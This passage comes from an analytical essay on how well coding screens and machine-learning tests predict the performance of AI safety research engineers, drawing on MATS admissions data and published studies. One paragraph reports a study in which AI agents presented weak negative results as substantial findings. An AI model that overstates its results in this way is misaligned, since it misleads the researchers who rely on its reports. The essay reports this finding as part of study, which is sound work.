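which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of fellows. For cohort 7 the standard error is 1/√54, or 0.14. Averaging the three values of z, with n − 3 as the weights, gives a pooled correlation of −0.09, with an interval from about −0.23 to 0.05. The data are therefore consistent with no relationship or a weak negative one, and they leave little room for a positive correlation among people who became fellows.

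Reviewers could see the test scores when they chose fellows, so the AUCs don't show that the test identified better researchers. The analyst also gave a zero to anyone caught cheating on the test. If reviewers rejected those people for cheating, that would raise the AUCs for a reason unrelated to coding ability.

MATS had expected coding scores to be useful, and its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* described a plan to pre-screen more applicants for software engineering ability. Later, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, written for MATS, listed CodeSignal scores, mentor ratings and job placements as measures of technical ability that had consistently risen. The mentor ratings in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* hardly support a consistent rise, averaging 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for cohorts 6 to 9. Mentors may have raised their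 standards as fellows improved, but the averages can't show whether they did.

Of the four separate ratings, research execution is the closest to experimental productivity. Its correlations with CodeSignal scores were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04, or about −0.07 pooled. Mission alignment had the most consistently negative correlations, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, or −0.25 pooled, with an interval from −0.38 to −0.11. This is the strongest of the four results, so it probably overstates the true correlation, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Strong programmers who apply to MATS may care less about its mission, or the admissions process may have created the pattern by accepting some people for their coding and others for their commitment.

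### How admission can hide a test's value

Admissions can hide a useful test even when the people admitted have a fairly wide range of scores. Suppose reviewers have a test score T and one other piece of evidence O, such as a judgement of the applicant's past research. The two are independent, and each has a validity of 0.30. With everything measured in standard deviations from the applicant average,

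performance = 0.3T + 0.3O + everything else.

The reviewers admit the top 10% of applicants on T + O, those with a total of at least 1.81. One applicant could reach that total with a test score of 1.81 and average research, and another with an average test score and research of 1.81. Both have an expected performance of 0.54. Their test scores are far apart, but the gap doesn't predict which of them will perform better, because the weaker coder is ahead by the same amount in research.

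The same thing happens on a smaller scale throughout the admitted group. Selection cuts the variance of the standardised total, (T + O)/√2, from 1 to 0.169, and leaves the variance of the difference, (T − O)/√2, at 1. Among those admitted,

- the variance of test scores is (0.169 + 1)/2 = 0.585;
- the covariance of test scores and performance is 0.3 × 0.169 = 0.051;
- the variance of performance is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.169 = 0.850.

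The correlation between test score and performance is then 0.051/√(0.585 × 0.850), or about 0.07. The other evidence also has a correlation of 0.07 with performance. The two signals were unrelated among applicants but now have a correlation of −0.71 with each other. The standard correction for range restriction raises the test's correlation with performance only from 0.07 to 0.09, because it assumes that the employer selected on the test alone.

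An employer would be mistaken to drop the test because of the 0.07 figure. Fellows selected on both the test and the other evidence would perform 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.53 for fellows selected on the other evidence alone.

Researchers who study university admissions have argued over the same problem. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated graduate admissions and found that the correlation between students' test scores and their performance depended as much on how the university had chosen them as on any causal relationship among applicants. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) makes a similar criticism of a study of American physics students, which grouped them by the rank of their PhD programme. A student with low test scores in a highly ranked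 programme probably had other strengths that got them in, and those strengths could make the test look less useful than it is.

The two-signal example probably exaggerates how heavily MATS relied on CodeSignal. It implies an AUC for admission of about 0.87, well above the 0.70 to 0.78 in the data. If the other evidence counted twice as much as the test, the AUC would be about 0.74, which is within that range. The table shows the expected correlation among fellows in each case, assuming the other evidence has a validity of 0.30 throughout.

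| Validity of the test among all applicants | Expected among fellows, equal weights | Expected among fellows, other evidence counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

A useless test would show a negative correlation among fellows, because people admitted for their coding scores would be weaker in other ways. MATS's pooled correlation of −0.09 is close to what a useless test would produce, but its interval also includes both results for a validity of 0.15. A validity of 0.30 looks unlikely, though it's possible if the other evidence was better than the table assumes. For example, if the other evidence had a validity of 0.50 and the two were weighted equally, a test with a validity of 0.30 would show a correlation of −0.05 among fellows.

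Near-zero correlations among fellows therefore don't show that the test is useless for assessing applicants, but they make it unlikely that the test strongly predicts mentors' ratings.

A regression can help because it compares fellows whose other evidence is similar. In the example, a regression on both signals would recover the 0.3 for each. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports regressions like this for all three cohorts, and CodeSignal's coefficient was still small or negative, which counts against the test. But each regression had at most 67 fellows and could include only what MATS had recorded centrally. They probably left out many of the reasons mentors chose people, such as a good interview or an answer to a stream's own question.

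Selection also affected another score in the same data. The composite score that MATS used to advance applicants to the empirical track in summer 2026 had an AUC of 0.82 for being ranked by a mentor among all 1,683 applicants, and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the mentors. The first figure overstates how well the composite predicted mentors' choices, because applicants who failed it usually had no chance of being ranked. The second probably understates it, because many of the weakest applicants had already been eliminated.

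### What the ratings measure

Fellows who score high on one of the four ratings tend to score high on the others. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the ratings that captures as much of their variation as possible. If the ratings were unrelated, this average would capture about 25% of the variation. It captured between 60% and 69% in cohorts 6 to 9, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

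The analyst attributes this overlap to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person affects each separate judgement. Some of the overlap could be real, since people with more domain skill should also run better experiments. It's harder to see why domain skill should go with commitment to a mission, unless mentors' general impressions affect both ratings. Having two people rate each fellow independently would help to distinguish a real relationship from a halo effect. If the halo effect is strong, a fellow might get a high rating for research execution because they are pleasant to work with, which a coding test can't predict.

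Fellows' overall ratings also vary little, so a test has little to predict. In each of cohorts 7 to 9, the middle half of fellows scored within 1.5 points of each other. Mentors differ in how generously they rate, and in summer 2026 the programme had nearly as many mentors as fellows. If earlier cohorts were similar, much of the difference between a 7 and an 8 could come from the mentor. That noise would lower the ratings' correlation with even a good test.

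A fellowship also differs from a job. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a full-time programme of 10 to 12 weeks in which fellows work on a mentored research project and should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. A mentor who meets a fellow for only an hour or so a week may judge their ideas and presentation fairly without ever reading their code. An engineer who writes reliable test harnesses could get little credit for them in twelve weeks but do well in a permanent job, where colleagues use the harnesses for years.

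MATS's other measures of how fellows did correlate only weakly with each other. Reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between these grades and mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7 to 9. The grades' correlations with the number of papers fellows later published were between −0.04 and 0.04. These measures might capture different parts of good research, or mostly noise. In either case, a test that predicted one of them well would probably predict the others badly. None of them measures whether a fellow's experimental results were correct.

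### Other predictors

Other information about applicants also predicted ratings poorly. The analyst ran regressions that combined CodeSignal scores with education and the amount of experience applicants described. For cohorts 8 and 9, the regressions also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together, these features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. The accompanying text gives a figure below 25% for every cohort, which contradicts the results for cohorts 8 and 9.

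Even these percentages are too high, because a regression with many features and few people fits some of the noise. The description suggests five features for cohort 7 and nine for the other two. A standard adjustment for overfitting lowers the figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%. The last two aren't bad by the standards of hiring research, where a combination of several methods with a validity of 0.47 would explain 22%.

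MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that human reviewers' scores explained more of the variation in fellows' ratings than automated counts of their skills did. A language model had labelled each of an applicant's skills as familiar, applied or expert, and the analyst counted the labels in each category. These counts explained only 5% of the variation in cohort 8 and 6% in cohort 9, hardly more than three random numbers would. The four reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18%. The comparison doesn't cover the full model-graded composite that MATS introduced in 2026, because nobody had recalculated it for earlier cohorts.

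Publication record was the most consistent predictor among the reviewers' scores. It helped predict mentors' ratings, and it was the strongest single predictor of whether fellows from cohorts 8 and 9 later published. The full models in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for later publication. These figures are probably much too high, because the analyst tested each model on the same fellows used to fit it, and the cohort 8 model had only 21 fellows. Fellows in cohort 9 had also had only about six months to publish. It is unsurprising that people who have published before tend to publish again, and this doesn't show that their experiments are more reliable.

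References were of little use to MATS in predicting how mentors would rate fellows. In cohort 9, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. With so few fellows and seven types of referee to compare, chance could easily produce gaps like these. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* also reports that knowing whether a fellow had a safety referee did not improve on predictions made from reviewers' scores.

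The analysis has no performance data for the written test of research judgement. MATS used the test in selecting the summer 2026 cohort, and mentors had not yet rated those fellows when the analysis appeared in May. It does compare the grades with mentors' choices among the 393 people who took the test:

| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
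| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 12% |

Applicants whom MATS caught misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the 64.4 average for the top grade. A team that looked only at scores would have put them among its best applicants. MATS also reports a correlation of 0.03 between this test and the composite, so the test may measure something that the application doesn't. But streams chose whether to use the test, and their mentors may have ranked people partly on the result.

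The five-hour take-home from Anthropic and OpenAI researchers is closer to an engineer's job than any of these. Neither CodeSignal nor the composite clearly predicted the results of the 87 people who completed it. Higher mathematics scores seemed to predict worse results, with a correlation of −0.17 and an interval from −0.37 to 0.05. This would be expected if some applicants reached the take-home because of their mathematics and others because of their engineering. Mentors evidently gave the take-home a lot of weight. According to MATS, the six people who received offers averaged 31.8 points, compared with 22.2 for the 80 whom the stream rejected after the test. This difference again reflects how mentors chose and does not measure how the six performed in the fellowship.

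Machine-learning engineering scores didn't help to predict mentors' choices either. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* estimated weights for the composite's five parts from data on 480 applicants who had reached the mentors. Research skills got 57% of the weight, mathematics 23% and software engineering 15%. Machine-learning engineering had a slightly negative coefficient, which the analyst set to zero. It had counted for more than the other two technical scores in deciding who reached the mentors, so looking only at those applicants would have hidden more of its value. A language model also assigned these scores by reading applications, so they are weak evidence of how well a practical machine-learning test would work.

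### Whether to drop the screen

The analyst calls the lack of correlation between CodeSignal scores and ratings a "robust finding" and recommends that MATS drop CodeSignal or give it less weight. Getting similar results in three cohorts makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't remove bias from the selection problem or the kind of ratings used, which were the same in all three.

The effect of using the test depends on its true validity among applicants. Suppose other evidence has a validity of 0.30 and is given twice as much weight as the test. If the test's validity is 0.15, using it raises the expected performance of the people admitted from 0.53 to 0.59 standard deviations above the applicant average. If its validity is zero, using it lowers their expected performance from 0.53 to 0.47. The gain and the loss are about the same size, and MATS's data don't show which case is true.

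The time applicants spend on the test is then a good argument for dropping the screen. The 924 people with scores in cohort 9 would have spent nearly 1,400 hours on a 90-minute test. A programme could instead use the score only to reject people who can barely program, which is much easier than ranking strong applicants. MATS's results provide little evidence about that use, because few such people are likely to have become fellows.

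In summer 2026, 14 applicants got a second chance because of their CodeSignal scores. Streams ranked five of them and none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally. This comparison gives only limited support for keeping the test, because the two groups also had very different composite scores. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average composite of 2.55 out of 4 for the applicants with high coding scores and 0.06 for the comparison group. The average for everyone in the empirical track who reached the mentors was 2.46, so it isn't clear why applicants with such good composites needed a special route.

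Streams ranked five of the 14 (36%), compared with 19% of everyone in the track who reached the mentors, which is a fairer comparison. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. MATS reports that among the 676 people in the track who reached the mentors and had coding scores, CodeSignal had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting who was ranked, and adding it to the composite raised the AUC by only 0.01.

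The 2026 cohort could eventually provide a better test of the coding screen. MATS left CodeSignal out of the composite that year, so most applicants advanced without regard to their coding scores. A test's value can be hidden when fellows with lower coding scores were selected for other strengths, and that should be less of a problem here. The fellowship ended in August, but MATS doesn't seem to have published the ratings. Applicants also took a customised version of the assessment, so the results wouldn't apply exactly to the earlier one. With 120 fellows, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about ±0.18.

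MATS still uses coding tests. The application page for its winter 2027 programme describes a 20-minute reasoning test in the initial application, then assessments of research judgement and technical implementation for people who advance in the empirical track. The coding assessment now takes three to five hours, at least twice as long as the old one. A longer test may well give a more reliable score, but the first fellows selected with it don't start until January 2027, so nobody can yet compare their scores with their research.

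## Whether machine-learning tests predict better than general software interviews

MATS's data mostly concern a general coding screen, so they can't show whether a machine-learning test would have done better. Many safety employers believe that it would. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Tests that sample the job predict performance better than tests that don't.
2. Research engineering differs enough from ordinary software work for this to matter.
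3. A few hours are enough to sample the part that differs.
4. Scores reflect ability more than prior exposure to the material.

### Tests that sample the job

General hiring research modestly supports this premise. Work samples barely outperform reasoning tests, but job-knowledge tests predict clearly better when they cover the specific job.

A machine-learning test can still be unlike the job. Writing byte-pair encoding from scratch is a machine-learning exercise, but METR's evaluation engineers spend their days connecting models to test software, reading logs and checking results. A staged coding project with no machine learning is arguably closer to that work.

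One remedy is to base the test on the team's own work. Romaniuk proposes drawing it from the role's stated responsibilities and from tickets (small work requests) that the team expects to handle soon. Candidates would use their normal tools, and the employer would stop testing once it had enough evidence to decide. A safety team could use a scorer bug from last month. Romaniuk offers this as a design for others to evaluate, so there is no evidence yet that it selects better engineers.

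MATS has come to a similar view from experience. Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders, said in the January 2026 episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* of The Cognitive Revolution podcast that MATS's favourite kind of evaluation was a problem that the mentor sets, because it came as close as possible to the actual research. Such problems are harder to administer, so other streams rely on proxies that he called "perhaps less specific than ideal".

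### How far research engineering differs from software work

If strong software engineers can learn the machine learning they need in a few weeks, a machine-learning test mostly shows who has already learned it. Several organisations have asked safety employers which skills they need.

yams, Carson Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety for MATS in early 2024. Interviewees said that virtually every role at the largest AI companies had a very high bar for software skill, because many developers would flounder in such large codebases. But they didn't think software skill was enough. Someone hired from outside the field to run experiments could need six months or more of further training, since deep knowledge of the domain mattered so much.

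The following year, a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations found a similar distinction (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). Several respondents thought that a short course or a fellowship could give talented or moderately experienced people enough background to be hired, except for technical research roles.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They still wanted candidates to have deeper machine-learning training, but several of the gaps they named were in general engineering, such as navigating a large production codebase. MATS concluded that the most essential and elusive skill was research taste, the ability to pick promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance. Interviewees also said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools, because they noticed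 badly designed code that junior engineers accepted.

Kidd was more encouraging to programmers in 2026, saying that an outstanding coder could get a job in AI safety. But he also said, without giving figures, that fellows with previous research experience did much better on average than those with less. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, an undated summary from an organisation that runs AI safety courses, describes the ideal engineer as someone who can turn vague requirements into working systems, even in an unfamiliar context.

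AI safety employers also invite software engineers to apply. FAR.AI describes its *Senior Research Engineer* role as suitable for an experienced machine-learning engineer or an experienced software engineer moving into safety. In another advert, FAR.AI welcomes strong software engineers who are new to machine learning, and lists experience with PyTorch and basic statistics as only preferable. In an alignment research advert, Anthropic accepts software, machine-learning or research engineering experience, but also looks for some experience contributing to empirical AI research.

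All of this evidence is employers' opinion, and the interviews and surveys come from organisations that train or advise people entering the field, which have some interest in finding gaps that training can fill. Still, the opinions suggest that safety employers think a good engineer can learn machine learning on the job, but that research judgement is much harder to acquire.

If that is right, a test of PyTorch fluency measures a temporary difference between candidates. Six months of catching up is one-sixth of a three-year job but longer than a 12-week fellowship, so a permanent employer should care less about existing machine-learning knowledge than a fellowship does. Both should care about judgement, and measuring it is a better reason to use a machine-learning test than measuring existing knowledge.

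AI agents provide unusual evidence that good engineering can occur without good research judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The original authors graded the agents' work on both questions and rejected it. Later models may do better, and the two skills probably go together more often in people, because an engineer who has built many systems has usually been wrong many times and had the chance to learn from it.

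### What a few hours can sample

METR's RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering. Each has a starting solution that scores 0 and a strong reference solution that scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts scored above 0 in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

An employer would want a spread like that, because a test can't help choose between candidates who all score alike. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the experts were told only to get the best score they could in the time, and that they had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores. But the 61 experts made only 71 attempts, so few of them tried more than one problem. The results therefore can't show how much of the spread came from skill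 rather than from a lucky idea or a problem that suited the person. Eight hours is also several times longer than most take-home tasks.

Some of the skills that distinguish research engineers take much longer than a day to show. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course over the following days. A two-hour test would have missed this failure. Some employers that MATS interviewed in 2025 thought even a three-month project was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

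Other important habits appear almost immediately. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experienced researchers to work on eight machine-learning problems. Each had up to 120 hours, including 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers designed experiments and interpreted the results, while an AI agent wrote and ran all the code. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best performers used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation.

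An interviewer could test for this habit in five minutes. Suppose three runs of the same training script, differing only in their random seeds, reach accuracies of 71.2%, 71.5% and 72.0%. A colleague changes the script, runs it once and gets 72.1%. The interviewer asks whether the team should adopt the change. A good candidate would ask for more runs, because the new result is only about half a point above the old average, and runs of the original script differ by up to 0.8 points.

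*TasteVal* also contains a task that an employer could adapt to test judgement without running any experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 completed experiments and asked AI models to predict each one's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same project. They measured the error as

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores,

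with a cap of 2. If earlier losses were 3.10, 3.00 and 2.96, the average change is 0.07. Someone who predicts 2.90 when the answer is 2.93 has an error of 0.03, or 0.43 when scaled. Always predicting the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, while random variation between runs made it impossible to get below about 0.21.

A candidate could make twenty such predictions in an hour and explain a few of them. That would give a more reliable score than one project, and the grading would be objective. Nobody seems to have tried this on job applicants. The employer would have to supervise the test, because models are already good at this kind of work. On the main *TasteVal* problems, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts to reach the same score.

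Assessing persistence and the willingness to abandon a failing project probably requires a longer trial. Some of MATS's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let a programme assess four or five times as many people as its current fellowships do but would produce less research.

### Ability and prior exposure

Familiarity with a codebase can greatly affect how long a task takes. METR asked outside contractors to fix issues in one of its own repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. On the four issues where METR had both times, staff took 5 to 20 minutes and contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, or roughly 5 to 18 times as long. One issue involved little more than adding simple comments to ten Python files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half.

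METR recruits its contractors for their professional experience, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain the gap. The contractors often didn't know the tools and methods that the repository used. For example, METR says they had to ask questions like "what is bootstrapping again?" (bootstrapping estimates the error in a result by resampling the data). Someone like this would look slow in an interview but might be as fast as anyone after a month on the job. The exact ratios are unreliable because they come from only four issues, but the gap is far larger than most differences in skill that interviewers try to detect.

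A machine-learning test can lead to the same mistake, since a task on linear probes favours anyone who has trained them before. General software interviews also reward preparation, but practising machine-learning exercises at least teaches skills that the job uses. Two hundred hours of debugging training runs would make someone a better research engineer, whatever the effect on their test score, but it is less clear that two hundred hours of coding puzzles like Two Sum would.

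Employers can also reduce the effect of exposure. Jaffe and Sherburn told their experts only roughly what the problem would be, then paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting work. An employer could send candidates a short introduction and a working example a week before the test. It should also record each candidate's experience with the topic. A useful test should predict who does well even among newcomers. If scores predict later performance only when newcomers and veterans are pooled, the test is mostly measuring experience, which the employer could have read on a CV.

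### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have given both kinds of test to the same people and then followed their work. Brown and Vaishampayan (2025), in *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines*, found little empirical research on how well any alternative to the usual technology interview works. MATS comes closest, with coding scores and take-home results for 87 applicants, but it hasn't published data on their later performance. Anthropic's belief that its performance take-home predicted good work is an impression and involves no comparison with another test.

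A direct comparison would need a lot of people. Suppose the machine-learning test has a validity of 0.30 and the general test 0.15, and the two tests correlate at 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 3 + 2(1 − c)(1.96 + 0.84)² / (z₁ − z₂)²

people. Here z₁ and z₂ are the two validities after the same transformation as in the MATS analysis, and they differ by 0.158. The term c, about 0.48, is the correlation between the two estimated validities, which arises because the same people took both tests. The answer is about 330 people.

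That figure assumes a perfect measure of performance. Noise in the measure shrinks both correlations and the gap between them, so the study needs more people. Giving each person only one of the tests is much less efficient, because differences between the two groups add more noise.

| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone takes both tests, perfect performance measure | 330 |
| Everyone takes both, two raters (reliability 0.75) | 440 |
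| Everyone takes both, one rater (reliability 0.60) | 560 |
| Each person takes one test, perfect performance measure | 1,260 |

With 100 people and a perfect measure, the study would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

In a study comparing the two tests, how the people were hired matters as much as how many there are. Suppose both tests have a validity of 0.30, and an employer hires the top 10% on its coding screen, then gives the new hires a machine-learning test and tracks their performance. Range restriction would reduce the correlation with performance to about 0.13 for the screen but only to about 0.20 for the machine-learning test. The employer would wrongly conclude that the machine-learning test was better. Hiring on the machine-learning test instead would reverse the result.

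Ideally, the employer would hire without regard to either score. A fellowship could give everyone both tests, keep the scores sealed, and choose people on other evidence. Some bias would remain if that evidence overlapped more with one test, as a portfolio of machine-learning projects would. A lottery among all applicants above a low bar would avoid this, though few mentors would agree to it. As a compromise, the fellowship could fill a fifth of its places by lottery and check whether the results in that group were similar to those for the other fellows.

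MATS is one of the few safety programmes large enough to run such a study. It had about 120 fellows in summer 2026, and Kidd said it planned three programmes a year. Three cohorts of that size would provide about 360 people, although the study would have to exclude fellows who work on policy. Smaller employers could pool their data if they used the same tests and performance measures.

The study should also measure how well the two tests predict when used together. In the example, the general test's validity of 0.15 comes entirely from its overlap with the machine-learning test (0.30 × 0.5), so an employer that already had the machine-learning score would gain nothing from the general one. But if both tests had a validity of 0.30, their combined validity would be about 0.35. An employer that hires the top 10% would get people who average 0.61 standard deviations above the average applicant,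 compared with 0.53 using either test alone. A team that already uses a coding screen mainly needs to know how much a machine-learning test would add.

### Measuring experimental output

The comparison is limited by how well performance is measured. Supervisors' ratings can miss errors that no one has found, and peer review is too inconsistent to be a good substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

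One alternative is to give everyone the same kind of project. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours turning an assigned research idea into experiments. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing whether the idea had come from a person or an AI model. Assigning the idea removes much of the luck in choosing a project. But 66 people had signed up, so about a third didn't finish. A study of hiring tests would need to include those people in its results, because failing to finish may be what a good test should predict.

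For engineers, a standard project could start with a working test harness, a research question and one hidden fault, such as a scorer that counts an empty file as a violation. The study could then record:

- whether the engineer reported the correct answer, and how confidently;
- how long it took, and how much computing;
- whether another researcher who reran the code got the same result;
- whether the engineer found the hidden fault before reporting.

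These measures cover both speed and reliability, the two parts of experimental productivity.

Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of efficiency could help with the second item. It compares how much computing two researchers need to reach the same score, so someone who needs 20 hours has a multiplier of 2 relative to someone who needs 40. This works well when the score is clear, such as when the aim is to lower a model's loss, but many safety questions have no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the two AI models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. A study of research engineers should probably include both kinds of problem.

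Where no clear score exists, experts could compare several people's work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), experts received a paper with one figure removed and ranked three or six attempts by AI agents to reproduce the figure. They could see the real figure, the code and a record of how the agent had worked, and had to justify their rankings. The same method would also work for engineers' attempts. Ranking also avoids the problem of graders giving different scores to work they consider equally good.

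The graders should know the code well. When METR had people score fixes to its repository, the maintainers' scores correlated with each other at around 0.9, while the contractors' correlated at 0.5 to 0.6. The maintainers were also faster, taking 3.5 minutes per fix compared with the contractors' 8.

Engineers would normally use AI agents to write code, so the study needs rules for their use. Giving everyone the same agent, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, makes people easier to compare. Letting them choose their own tools is closer to real work, but some of the differences in their results would then come from the tools. Either way, the tests and the project should follow the same stated rules, because changing the rules between them could weaken the correlation.

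A standard project has a serious weakness as a measure of job performance because it is itself a longer work sample. A short machine-learning test might predict project results well just because the two tasks are alike, without predicting typical performance. Researchers would therefore also need to assess the work people did in their regular jobs.

Using people's existing projects would also cost less. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts' pay, a 100-hour project for 330 people would cost about $3.9 million. Spending ten hours per person rerunning and checking results from their existing projects would cost about $390,000. Those projects would differ in difficulty, which adds noise, but a programme could give a short standard project to a random subset of people to see whether the two measures agree.
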